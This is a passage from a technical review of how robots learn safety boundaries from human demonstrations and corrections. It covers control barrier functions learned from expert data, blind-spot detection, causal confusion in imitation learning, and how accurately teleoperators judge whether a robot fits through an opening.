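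Full braking keeps *h* constant, so wherever *h* is zero or more, the robot has at least one control that satisfies the condition. In the last row, the robot is still on solid floor but can no longer stop in time, so like the loud turbine, it is undamaged but cannot recover.

The distance *d* alone would not work as the safety function. Braking changes the speed *v* first and the distance only later, so *d* shrinks at the rate *v* whatever the robot does at that moment. When the robot is 1 m from the drop and moving at 2 m/s, *d* falls at 2 m/s but the condition allows only 1 m/s, so no braking command can satisfy it. A classifier could therefore separate the floor from the drop perfectly and still not be a control barrier function.

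The stopping distance has a simple formula, but most robots are harder to describe. Guerrier and colleagues list limitations of the approach: a suitable *h* is difficult to write, the approach needs a model of the system, and designers don't know the largest possible safe region in advance. Learning *h* from demonstrations is meant to help with the first limitation.

### Constraints at the demonstrated states

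Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, assume that the designer knows f and g and has recordings of safe states *xᵢ* together with the controls *uᵢ* that an expert used there. In simplified form, the software solves:

minimise ‖h‖

subject to h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe at recorded states

h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe at points labelled unsafe

∇h(xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)uᵢ) + α(h(xᵢ)) ≥ γ_dyn at recorded states

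The three γ values are small positive margins. An ordinary classifier lacks the last constraint. For each state, a control barrier function needs at least one control that works, and the expert's recorded action is a candidate because it kept the system safe.

All the recorded states are safe, so the researchers generate the unsafe points by computer. They draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state and treat the union of these balls as the region the data cover. They then wrap a thin layer around this region, fill it with sample points and label them all unsafe. Nobody has to visit these points or record a control there.

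Many of these labels may mark safe states as unsafe, since the layer marks where the data end, whether or not danger begins there. The labels are still necessary because the method has a known control only near the recordings. If *h* stayed positive further out, the robot could move into places where nobody has shown how to keep it safe.

When an expert drives in circles, the layer also includes points labeled unsafe in the middle of the circle, even if the middle is clearly safe. The designer can leave those points out if the robot can't get from the middle to a real hazard without first crossing the learned safe ring, because the barrier function can keep the robot in the ring once it enters.

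### From samples to the whole region

The constraints hold at a finite number of points, but a proof has to cover everything in between. Robey and colleagues close the gap with a limit *L* on how steeply *h* can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. SafeOpt relies on the same kind of limit. If every point *x* in the unsafe layer lies within a distance ε̄ of a sample, then

h(x) ≤ −γ_unsafe + L × ε̄

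This is negative as long as ε̄ is smaller than γ_unsafe / L. By the same argument, *h* stays at or above zero around the recorded states. The constraint on the rate of change also extends from each recorded state to the small ball around it, so a control recorded in that state works throughout the ball.

The researchers' first test shows how demanding this is. They covered the safe part at a spacing of 0.0167 and the unsafe layer at 0.0333, with margins of 0.1 for γ_safe, 0.3 for γ_unsafe and 0.01 for γ_dyn. Dividing each margin by its spacing gives the steepest change that the proof can tolerate:

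| Constraint | Margin | Spacing | Steepest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is positive at safe points | 0.1 | 0.0167 | 6 per unit of distance |
| h is negative at unsafe points | 0.3 | 0.0333 | 9 per unit of distance |
| The recorded control works | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.6 per unit of distance |

Larger margins would allow wider spacing, but they also make *h* steeper, because it has to drop from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between the recorded states and the layer. The researchers therefore don't apply the first constraint to recorded states too close to the layer. For example, if *h* may change by at most 5 per metre, a drop of 0.4 needs a buffer 8 cm wide. Some states in that buffer may end up outside the boundary even though the expert drove through them safely.

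How the operator drives also affects the result. Robey and colleagues advise that demonstrations should show how to move away from the unsafe region, because a control that raises *h* makes the last constraint easy to satisfy without a steep function. An operator who approaches a wall and backs away therefore supplies more useful controls than one who only drives along it. Machines with weak motors or brakes make the problem harder, since even a good operator can't turn them away quickly.

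### Tests in two and six dimensions

The first test used a simulated system with two state variables and an automatic controller as the expert. The data covered a ring with an inner radius of about 0.13 and an outer radius of about 0.47. The learned safe region was a narrower ring, from about 0.23 to 0.40, with a little over half the area of the first. Simulated runs that started outside the safe region moved into it, including some that started well beyond the region where the proof applies.

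Robey and colleagues checked the conditions of their theorem in this test and found that they held at every sample. They used the steepness measured at each sample as the upper limit for the ball around it. The proof needs a limit that holds throughout the ball, so the check could miss a steeper patch between samples. This is probably a small worry because the samples are so close together.

The second test was more realistic. Two simulated aircraft, described by six variables, had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from an automatic controller started in 400 random positions, and the other from people flying both aircraft in a web-based simulator. The researchers trained a neural network on each set, then tested both networks with the aircraft facing each other, on course to collide without a filter. Both networks steered the aircraft apart from every starting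 position tested, although a barrier function derived by hand let them pass closer together.

In this test, the unsafe samples came from a rule the designers already knew: the aircraft must not come too close to each other. People showed how to keep the aircraft apart, but they did not have to identify the hazard.

The researchers also judged the networks only by how the aircraft flew. When *h* is a neural network, they replace the constraints with penalties, so training can finish with some constraints still broken. It is also hard to calculate reliable limits on the steepness of a network, and especially of its gradient, which appears in the last constraint. The flights are encouraging evidence, but the theorem doesn't prove that the networks are safe.

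### Allowing for errors in the model and the sensors

The proof so far requires exact equations and exact measurements. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, replace both with estimates whose errors have known limits. Their condition subtracts the worst effect that those errors could have:

∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖ × (Δ_f + Δ_g‖u‖) − C × Δ_x ≥ 0

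Here f̂ and ĝ are the model, Δ_f and Δ_g bound its errors, and Δ_x bounds the error in the estimated state. *C* bounds how quickly the other terms change with the state.

In the braking example, suppose the model is exact and the robot knows its speed, but its distance sensor may be wrong by 20 cm. At a measured distance of 2 m, the robot must brake at 1.2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². At 1.2 m it must brake fully, and below that no control satisfies the condition, so the designer has to choose a more cautious *h*. Larger error limits make it harder to find any function that works.

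Lindemann and colleagues also choose the unsafe points differently, because filling a layer with samples is hard when the data have an irregular shape. They relabel the outermost recorded states as unsafe, even though the expert visited them without harm. To find these states, the software counts how many other states have each state among their *k* nearest neighbours, and selects the states with low counts. States at the edge usually have lower counts because they don't have other states on all sides.

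The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane. An automatic controller produced the demonstrations during a left turn. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal value of its speed controller, its distance from the planned path, and its heading error. The researchers estimated an error limit of 0.1 for each part of the model. They set *k* to 200 and chose the cut-off so that 40% of the recorded states counted as unsafe.

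With perfect measurements, the learned controller drove from many starting positions on the training course and on a second course that had supplied no data. One run on the second course ended in a collision. In another version, an 18-layer neural network used dashboard camera images to estimate the car's distance from the path, with an assumed error limit of 0.1. The car received the other three variables directly. This controller strayed further from the path than the expert, which still had perfect measurements.

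The collision doesn't disprove the theorem, because the second course lay outside the training data and the researchers had not established that every condition held there. They train *h*, check the conditions, adjust the settings and repeat until the result is satisfactory. They acknowledge that satisfying every constraint may be impossible in practice.

### Better labels for the unsafe side

Labelling the edge of the data as unsafe wastes safe ground and can misplace the boundary. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, instead use constraint inference, which looks for states that the expert avoided at some cost to the task. Their method needs a *reference controller*, which does the task without regard for safety, and it works in a loop:

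1. The reference controller drives the simulated system from random starting points. A constraint function, which begins as zero everywhere, labels the states as safe or unsafe.
2. The software trains a neural control barrier function on these labels and uses it to filter the reference controller.
3. It compares the filtered runs with the expert's runs. States that only the filtered runs visit become more likely to count as unsafe, and states that the expert visits become more likely to count as safe.
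4. It repeats the process with the new labels.

The researchers compared the resulting barrier functions with three alternatives on four simulated systems. One alternative was the method of Lindemann and colleagues. Another had the same kind of training data as the new method but received the true safety labels, so it shows how much accuracy the inferred labels cost. The table gives the percentage of runs that collided or entered the forbidden region, followed by the percentage that succeeded:

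| Task | Edge of the data labelled unsafe | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The third alternative labels a state unsafe if the system reaches it through an action the expert would rarely choose. With this method, the quadrotor collided in 65.7% of runs and succeeded in 2.8%.

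Inferred labels worked almost as well as true ones on the pendulum and the car. On the quadrotor, they led to more than ten times as many collisions as true labels did. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that uses a coarse search for safe controls until the last round and trains the barrier function only then. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

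The comparison with the method of Lindemann and colleagues is a little uneven, because Yang and Sibai's method can use information about where the reference controller would have gone, while the older one has only the demonstrations and a model. The new method also depends on a threshold that separates safe labels from unsafe ones. Yang and Sibai found the results highly sensitive to this threshold and used values from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the task. They recommend trying several values on validation data, which is much easier in simulation than on a real robot.

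Yang and Sibai cite an earlier proof that an ideal version of constraint inference can recover exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. This requires demonstrations that cover enough of the safe region. They also say that neural barrier functions lack the correctness guarantees of the classical methods, so Yang and Sibai's results are measured success rates, not proofs.

### Learning from positions alone

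All three methods need a model of how controls affect the system, and Robey and colleagues' method also needs the expert's controls. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from recorded states without actions. It builds on *adversarial imitation learning*, in which one part of the software, the discriminator, learns to tell the robot's runs from the expert's while the robot learns to make its runs look like the expert's.

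The researchers give the discriminator the form of a barrier condition. For a step from state *s* to state *s′*, it calculates

h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s))

A high value means the step keeps or restores a good margin. The training procedure labels all the expert's data as safe and all the robot's own data as unsafe. This is crude, especially later in training, when the robot may be driving safely along the expert's route, so that the same states get both labels.

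In a simulated maze, the researchers added this condition to three existing imitation methods and tested them with a wall where the maze had been open during training. Collisions fell from 20.5% to zero for GAIL, which trains a policy, and from 12.3% to zero for MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model. The third method, AIRL, had no collisions with or without the condition, so a collision-free result alone doesn't show that a barrier function is responsible. Adding the condition also lowered MPAIL's average reward from 0.455 to 0.338.

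The researchers then trained the methods in simulation from a small number of real recordings and ran them on a real robot, five times in each of four obstacle layouts:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with the barrier condition | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| MPAIL with the barrier condition | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

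The reduction in collisions is large, but 20 runs without a collision prove little about rare failures, as was true on the pallet. GAIL with the barrier condition stayed safe but almost never finished the task. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that their method can be too cautious when the expert demonstrates only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

This method uses the barrier condition to guide training, but nobody verifies afterwards that the condition holds throughout the safe region. The robot also learns from its own bad runs, so that stage is safest in a simulator.

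### What the proofs take for granted

The theorems of Robey and colleagues and of Lindemann and colleagues are only as good as their assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false | What the experiments checked |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of motion are right, or their error stays within a known limit | A control has a different effect from the predicted one | The two-variable test used known equations; the CARLA tests used estimated limits |
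| The measurements are right, or their error stays within a known limit | The filter chooses a control for the wrong state | Most tests had perfect measurements; the camera test used an assumed limit |
| The samples are dense enough for the steepness of *h* | A state between two samples has no safe control | Robey and colleagues checked this at the samples in the two-variable test |
| The demonstrations and the balls around them are safe | The robot stays inside a region that contains a hazard | The designers knew the hazards in advance |

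The proof also assumes that the control can be updated continuously, while many robots update their commands at fixed intervals. In the braking example, a robot at the 1 m mark that brakes a tenth of a second late first travels 20 cm, to 0.8 m, where it can no longer stop in time. The basic theorem doesn't account for this delay, although a designer can allow for it.

Dense coverage is the assumption that limits the method most. To cover a region of width *r* at spacing ε in *n* dimensions, the software needs on the order of (r/ε)ⁿ samples. A spacing of 0.0167, as in the two-variable test, means about 60 samples along each direction of a region one unit wide. If an operator recorded ten new states a second and never repeated one, the effort would be:

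| State variables | Samples | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 13 million | 15 days |
| 6 | 47 billion | about 150 years |

Real demonstrations fill only a small part of this space, and Robey and colleagues note that covering just the useful part greatly reduces the size of the region. Halving the spacing between samples in six dimensions still multiplies their number by 64. An operator's driving also produces samples along lines, which don't fill a volume. In the two-variable test, the researchers chose samples to cover the region evenly, which would be hard for a person driving a robot.

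With too little data, software that enforces every constraint exactly may find no solution, or the later check on steepness will fail. Either way, the designer learns that the proof doesn't hold. Training a neural network with penalties always produces a function, which can look convincing even when it violates some of the constraints. The share of recorded states where it violates a constraint is worth reporting, but even if that share is zero, the constraints may fail between those states.

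However much data there is, someone still has to know that the demonstrations are safe. If ε is larger than the operator's distance from a drop, as θ was in the ledge example, the region includes empty air. The robot could then fall even with a correct proof that it stays inside the region.

A proof is most realistic for a small part of a slow tracked robot's job, such as stopping before a drop, where the danger depends mostly on distance and speed. An operator could record stops at closely spaced distances and speeds, and an engineer could measure the braking force on several surfaces and use the lowest value. A whole climb over rubble also involves flippers, pitch, roll and changing grip, so a barrier function learned for it is better treated as a candidate that still needs randomly chosen test runs.

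## What goes wrong when the operator sees more than the robot?

An operator walking beside a rescue robot may notice that a patch of grass sags slightly, or remember that a floor gave way last week. The robot's sensors may record neither. The difference between what the operator perceives and what the sensors record is the *information gap*.

This extra knowledge is much of the reason for asking a person to correct the boundary. But the software can only store a correction together with the robot's own reading of the place, and it then applies the correction wherever that reading recurs.

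### A hundred patches of grass

Suppose a field has 100 patches of ground that the robot reads identically as flat, green and free of obstacles. The soil is firm under 80 of them, and there is a hole under each of the other 20. The operator can see the difference, so they drive the robot across the 80 firm patches and steer around the rest.

The software has now recorded 80 crossings, all safe. By the formula for runs without a failure, this is compatible with a failure rate of at most 3.7%. When the robot later crosses such patches under its own policy, it falls into a hole one time in five. More demonstrations by the same operator would lower the estimated failure rate without correcting the bias. An operator who waits for dry weather creates a similar bias, but the designer could log the weather, whereas nothing in these recordings distinguishes the patches the operator chose from the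 ones they avoided.

The distance rule and constraint inference would fail in the same way, since both treat whatever the operator has driven over as safe. If the software stored map positions instead of readings, it could mark each of the 20 holes, but those marks would be useless in the next field.

Now suppose the operator presses a button at every patch they refuse to cross. The reading then has 80 safe labels and 20 unsafe ones. A deterministic boundary always gives the same answer to the same reading, so it has to accept all 100 patches or reject all 100. A rule that decides at random has a third option:

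| Rule for this reading | Firm patches crossed | Holes entered | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Accept one patch in 20 at random | 4 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

If the limit on missed hazards is 5%, a deterministic boundary must reject every patch with this reading, including the 80 good ones. The random rule meets the limit on average, but one in five of the crossings it allows still ends in a hole.

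Even this result depends on which hazards the designer counts. Suppose the data also contain 400 unsafe steps and drops, and the function rejects them all. If it accepted all 20 holes, it would miss 20 of 420 hazards, or 4.8%, and would pass. The designer should therefore check the limit separately for readings that have both safe and unsafe labels.

Recording refusals is cheap, but it takes a deliberate signal from the operator, because a detour alone is ambiguous.

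### Blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) formally defines this problem. The system learns its policy in a simulator, then acts in a world with features the simulator lacked. In one example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances keeps driving when it should pull over for one. A reading is a *blind spot* if the policy would choose an action that is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that reading.

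Under this definition, a single hole among the 100 patches would make the reading a blind spot. One "unacceptable" label therefore proves that a reading is a blind spot, but a reading with only "acceptable" labels could still be one, however many it has.

Labels from demonstrations are less reliable than labels from corrections. When the operator's action differs from the one the robot had planned, the software can mark the robot's sensor reading as a possible blind spot, but both actions may have been acceptable. Corrections don't have this problem, because the operator watches the robot act and stops it only when its action is unacceptable.

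To combine the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard method for noisy labels:

1. It averages the labels for each reading to get a first guess at whether the reading is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, it estimates how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe readings receive each label.
3. It uses those rates to reweigh the labels and revise the guesses.
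4. It repeats the last two steps until the guesses settle.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of readings are blind spots, that a blind spot gets an "unacceptable" label 20% of the time, and that a safe reading never does. Five "acceptable" labels in a row then lower the probability of a blind spot from 10% to 3.5%, and 20 lower it to about 0.1%. These updates are sensible if someone picks the situations at random. But in the grass field, the operator's 80 hand-picked crossings would lower the probability to about two in a billion.

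The combined labels train a classifier to predict which unlabelled readings are blind spots. Blind spots are rare, so the classifier could make few errors by calling everything safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data. They then set the classifier's threshold so that it flags about as many blind spots as the data contain.

The tests used two simple games, with a program playing the operator. In Catcher, a paddle has to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit, but the learner can't tell the two apart. In FlappyBird, a bird has to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but the learner can't tell what the pipes are made of. The table shows the results for a lenient operator, who objects only to the more serious mistakes. The F1 score combines the share of flagged readings that were real blind spots with the share of blind spots that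 the classifier flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In FlappyBird, the learner asked the operator what to do whenever the classifier flagged its reading.

| Source of the labels | F1 on unlabelled readings, Catcher | Reward, FlappyBird | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random situations, each one judged | 0.70 | not reported | not reported |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, every difference marked | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
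| Demonstrations, differences reviewed afterwards | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| No labels, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| No labels, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

The operator's review of the demonstrations removed false labels, but the learner then did worse than one that never asked. In Catcher, a good operator stays well away from bad fruit, and most differences at that distance are harmless. After the review, the learner had few warnings left and no data from near the bad fruit, so it went there without asking. Corrections worked better because the learner's own policy took it towards the danger before the operator stepped in. In the grass field, this would mean letting the robot choose its route and stopping it at the edge of each hole.

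*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), a longer study from the same group, found that imperfect demonstrations could improve blind spot detection because they led to more varied labels. It also suggested adding a few corrections to a set of demonstrations.

This assumes that blind spots correlate with something the robot records. For instance, ambulances tend to be large, so the classifier can learn to flag large vehicles. If firm grass and grass over a hole give the same reading, the classifier can only flag the holes by flagging every patch of grass.

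### Measurements the robot has but misuses

Sometimes the sensors record the hazard, but the robot has learned to ignore it. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, look for such measurements by predicting a person's actions from everything the robot records. They remove any measurement that doesn't improve the prediction beyond what the robot already uses. If the person and the robot choose different actions while one of the remaining measurements is active, the software labels the situation a blind spot.

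This selection was essential in the highway simulation. The robot had learned to drive among green trees and without ambulances, while the demonstrations had red trees and some ambulances. With the selection, the system learned to hand control to the person when an ambulance was near, and with enough demonstrations it did about as well as the best possible hand-over rule. Without the selection, it treated red trees as a warning and gave the person control all the time. A poor detector gives only partial protection. If it recognises 30% of ambulances, the system can learn to hand over only for those.

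A robot can also rely on the wrong one of its measurements, which is known as *causal confusion*. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns to brake from video of a human driver. If the video includes the dashboard, the car can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the brake light. But the light comes on only after the driver brakes, so when the car drives itself, the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. With the dashboard covered, the car has to learn from the road and drives well.

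The information gap differs from causal confusion, in which the robot records everything the expert uses. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the difficulty in causal confusion as not knowing which of the recorded inputs cause the expert's actions. The two problems can occur together. Suppose the operator in the grass field slows down before steering around each hole, and the software records speed as part of the state. The safety function may learn that slow driving means danger. It would then do well on new recordings of the same operator, but a robot that never slows down for holes would never trigger the warning.

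De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier driving experiment by other researchers that shows how misleading a test on recordings can be. One policy received the car's recent path as an extra input and another didn't:

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Average distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
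| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in driving is less certain than the averages suggest.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then test which subset is right. They can run the network with different subsets and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. On two simple control tasks, comparing rewards identified the true causes within tens of runs. Asking the expert also helped on those tasks, but it failed on the video games they tried.

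Comparing rewards on a real robot would mean running policies that are likely to be wrong, so it should be done in a simulator. Another option is to record what the demonstrator pays attention to. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses the demonstrator's gaze to discourage a policy from relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

### Teachers that know too much

Engineers often create an information gap on purpose. They train a teacher policy in a simulator, with access to exact positions and contact forces, and then train a student policy to copy it using only the real robot's sensors. The teacher's extra inputs are called *privileged information*. These methods mostly improve task performance and don't learn a safety boundary, but they have the same difficulty.

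In the grass field, a student that copies the operator learns that people cross this kind of patch 80% of the time. If it chooses at random at that rate, it will cross 80 of the 100 patches and fall into about 16 holes, while the operator fell into none. The best response to the ambiguous reading is probably to go around every time, a policy the operator never demonstrated. *Racing the Clock* (2026) describes earlier work that measures this *imitation gap* by averaging the expert's actions over whatever the student can't observe, as in the 80% figure here.

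Better imitation can't close such a gap. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that exact imitation may be impossible if the teacher relies on a fact the student can't infer from its past observations. The student then needs more sensors or a response that works whatever that fact is.

Some researchers change the teacher instead. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) proposes training the teacher to behave only in ways the student can imitate. With a human teacher, the closest equivalent is to restrict what the person can see.

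### Giving the operator the robot's view

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested such a restriction on a real robot arm. People watched through the arm's cameras and steered it to push pegs of different shapes into matching holes. In some demonstrations, software hid the hole's shape on the operator's screen but kept the full images in the recording. These "blindfolded" operators had to search for the right angle and needed 1.2 to 2.8 times as many steps as when the shape was visible, depending on the shape.

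The researchers trained policies on a square and a star, then tested them on two new shapes:

| What the operators saw | Operators' success | Robot's success, plus | Robot's success, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Shape of the hole hidden | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate noise over the whole image | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise over the whole image | 58% | 21% | 54% |

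The gains are large, but hiding too much ruins the demonstrations. The researchers leave open how to find the right amount.

They also derive a limit on how far the copied policy can fall short of the best one. Part of that limit grows with √(I/m), where *I* measures how much information about the particular task goes into the operator's decisions and *m* is the number of different tasks demonstrated. Cutting *I* to a quarter therefore shrinks this part as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

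A robot that misses the hole with a peg can slide the peg across the board and try again, so searching does little harm. In the grass field, an operator limited to the robot's view would find the holes by driving into them. The recordings would at least reflect the real risk, with about 20 falls in 100 crossings, but the robot might not survive the falls. Restricting the view also removes the knowledge that made the operator's corrections valuable. The restriction suits simulators and tasks where mistakes are harmless.

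The view also affects how people drive. In Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues' *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (2016), operators drove a tracked robot over rubble, stairs and forest floor, mostly using only a map and the robot's position from its sensors. Runs in which they could also watch the robot directly tended to be faster, but an experienced operator drove more harshly in them and incurred high penalties for steep tilts and rough motion. A direct view may therefore lead to recordings of driving that is closer to the robot's limits.

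### Touching what the laser can't measure

The same tracked robot had an arm, which the researchers used to fill in missing height measurements. A laser scanner records the height of each 10 cm wide tile of ground around the robot, but water, smoke or an obstacle in the way can leave some heights blank.

For each of five flipper settings, the software predicts a range of possible values for *q*, the total future reward, and allows for everything the missing heights might be. The reward includes a large penalty for dangerous states, so a negative *q* counts as unsafe. The safety function is the probability that *q* isn't negative:

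S(c, x̃) = P(q ≥ 0 | c, x̃)

Here *c* is the flipper setting and x̃ contains the measurements the robot does have. The robot may use a setting only if S is above a chosen limit. In one example, the best setting has an S of about 0.5 and the limit is 0.8, so the robot stops and its arm starts touching the blank tiles. The arm continues until a setting passes or no blank tiles are left. If no setting passes, the software prompts the operator to take over the flippers.

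Keeping track of which heights were missing improved the results. When the researchers hid more than 40% of the tiles and filled the gaps by interpolation, the share of situations in which the software chose an acceptable setting fell rapidly towards 40 to 50%. Methods that allowed for many possible heights did much better. *Data-driven Policy Transfer with Imprecise Perception Simulation* (2018) reports a similar result for a tracked robot of this kind. Its network receives one grid of heights and another that shows which cells the robot has measured. Policies that received zeros or interpolated heights in the gaps did worse in real tests.

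There is less evidence for the arm itself. Pecka and colleagues compared several orders for touching the tiles, but they simulated the touches by revealing heights already recorded. *Safe Obstacle Traversal with Incomplete Data*, a thesis from the Czech Technical University, describes experiments with a real arm and aluminium foil, which was used because the laser can fail to measure reflective surfaces. The arm measured the missing heights, and the robot used them to cross safely.

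The grass field is harder to handle than foil because the height map has no gaps there. The laser measures the top of the grass, so the map looks complete and nothing triggers the robot to probe with its arm. The operator's refusals can trigger it. With 80 safe labels and 20 unsafe ones, the estimated probability of a safe crossing is 0.8, so a robot that requires 0.95 would stop and probe. If the arm can press down hard enough to find the holes, the robot can then use all 80 firm patches.

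Pecka and colleagues call exploration with the arm inherently slow. At an assumed 30 seconds per patch, probing all 100 would take 50 minutes. The arm also has to reach the ground without the robot driving onto it.

### More sensors or a memory

A new sensor can distinguish holes from firm patches that previously gave the same reading, so the robot need not stop at every patch. Suppose the sensor raises an alarm over 19 of the 20 holes and, by mistake, over 8 of the 80 firm patches. The missed-hazard rate is then 5%, exactly at the limit, and the false-alarm rate falls from 100% to 10%. The robot could cross the other 73 patches without an alarm, but one of them hides a hole, so one crossing in 73 would still end in a fall. The old recordings also lack the new measurement, so someone has to collect the labels again.

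Memory can help when the missing fact was visible to the robot earlier. For example, the robot may have passed a hole from a side where the grass didn't cover it. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a history of its observations, because different situations can look the same at one moment but need different actions. A longer history won't help if the hole was hidden from every side.

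Memory can also bring back causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes learners that use the history mainly to infer the previous action and repeat it. An operator who is steering around a hole will usually keep steering, so repeating the previous action matches the recordings well. But a robot that has learned to do this would keep going straight if it hadn't already started to turn.

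### Asking for help

If the robot can't tell from a reading whether a patch is firm, it can stop and ask the operator. The operator's answer then applies only to that patch, so the software doesn't have to extend it to every patch that looks the same. This keeps all 80 firm patches in use and avoids the holes, as long as the operator judges each patch correctly.

Each query takes the operator's attention. In the grass field, the robot would query the operator 100 times to avoid 20 holes. Querying less often lets some mistakes through. In FlappyBird, the learner trained on corrections queried the operator 14% of the time and lost far less reward than one that never queried, but it still did much worse than one that always queried.

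The operator also has to be able to perceive more than the robot when it sends a question. Rescue operators often work at a distance, with only the robot's map and camera images. If they see only the same flat, green patch as the robot, they have no better basis for an answer.

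## How reliable is a person's judgement of what is safe for a robot?

Operators who work by camera also misjudge things that the camera does show. Keith Jones, who studies how people use machines, thinks the rescue robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 performed well overall, but they often got stuck, which can destabilise the rubble and slow the rescue (Vision Systems Design, *teleoperated search and rescue robot operators*, 2011). According to Butler's *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation* (2008), the operators there had trouble telling whether a robot would fit through an opening.

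An operator's mistake becomes a mistake in the safety boundary when the software trains on it. To see how, take the invented climbing robot again. It can climb steps up to 18 cm, and its software puts the boundary halfway between the highest safe example and the lowest unsafe one. With examples at 12 and 24 cm, the boundary happens to be exactly right. One more label from the operator changes that:

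| What the operator does | New boundary | Error for the robot's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot on a 15 cm step that it would have climbed | 13.5 cm | 4.5 cm of false alarms |
| Looks at a 20 cm step and calls it safe | 22 cm | 4 cm of missed hazards |
| Climbs a 20 cm step by hand, with flipper movements that the policy can't copy | 22 cm | 4 cm of missed hazards |

The first operator is too cautious, the second is too confident, and the third is a better driver than the robot. Anyone who tried the step that the overconfident operator labelled safe would soon find the error. The skilled operator's label is true when they are driving, so it would seem to be confirmed if they repeated the climb. The cautious operator's false alarms may last longest, because the robot will now avoid 15 cm steps and so won't discover that it can climb them.

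### Will the robot fit through the gap?

Judging whether a robot fits through a gap is a useful test because the right answer can be measured. Butler describes an experiment by Fune, Moore, Gomer and Pagano (2006) in which people watched live video from a robot as it approached an opening, then said whether it could pass without touching the sides. The robot needed a gap of 58.0 cm. On average, people underestimated this, putting the limit at 47.8 cm with a low camera, 50.9 cm with a middle one and 50.7 cm with a high one. Rescue robots commonly had the camera in the low position, which gave the worst result.

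Software trained on these answers would accept openings 7 to 10 cm narrower than the robot needs. In her own experiment, Butler showed people 60 videos of openings and asked them to judge the widths. The openings looked slightly larger when no part of the robot was in view. Showing the robot in motion made no difference.

A more recent test gave a similar result with a wider view. Weidensager, Brade and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Estimation in a Telepresence Scenario Using a 360° Monoscopic Camera*, had 16 people look through a headset at live video from a vehicle 60 cm wide. When the gap was 56 cm, too narrow for the vehicle, 62.5% of the judgements were wrong. When it was 65 cm, wide enough for the vehicle to fit, only 4.7% were wrong. The participants had practised by holding the front of the vehicle's body in front of them and judging real gaps.

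The camera seems to be part of the problem, since people accept narrower gaps when they watch the robot on a screen than when they look at it directly. Moore, Gomer and colleagues (2009) studied both views in *Perception of Robot Passability With Direct Line of Sight and Teleoperation*, and Weidensager and colleagues cite that paper as agreeing with their own result.

One likely cause is the height of the camera. People partly judge sizes by their own eye height, and a camera close to the ground distorts these judgements. Butler describes a 1987 experiment by Mark in which people stood on 10 cm blocks and judged the highest seat they could sit on. At first they answered as if they were still their normal height. Their answers improved over repeated trials, probably because they walked around on the blocks between trials. A remote operator doesn't get this kind of practice with their own body.

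Getting a robot through a gap also depends on how well the operator steers. Jones, Schmidlin and Johnson (2009), in *Tele-operators´ judgments of their ability to drive through apertures*, found that people judged the robot's dimensions accurately but not their own control over it. Vision Systems Design reports a later study by the same three researchers, in which untrained operators overestimated their driving ability and practice improved their judgement.

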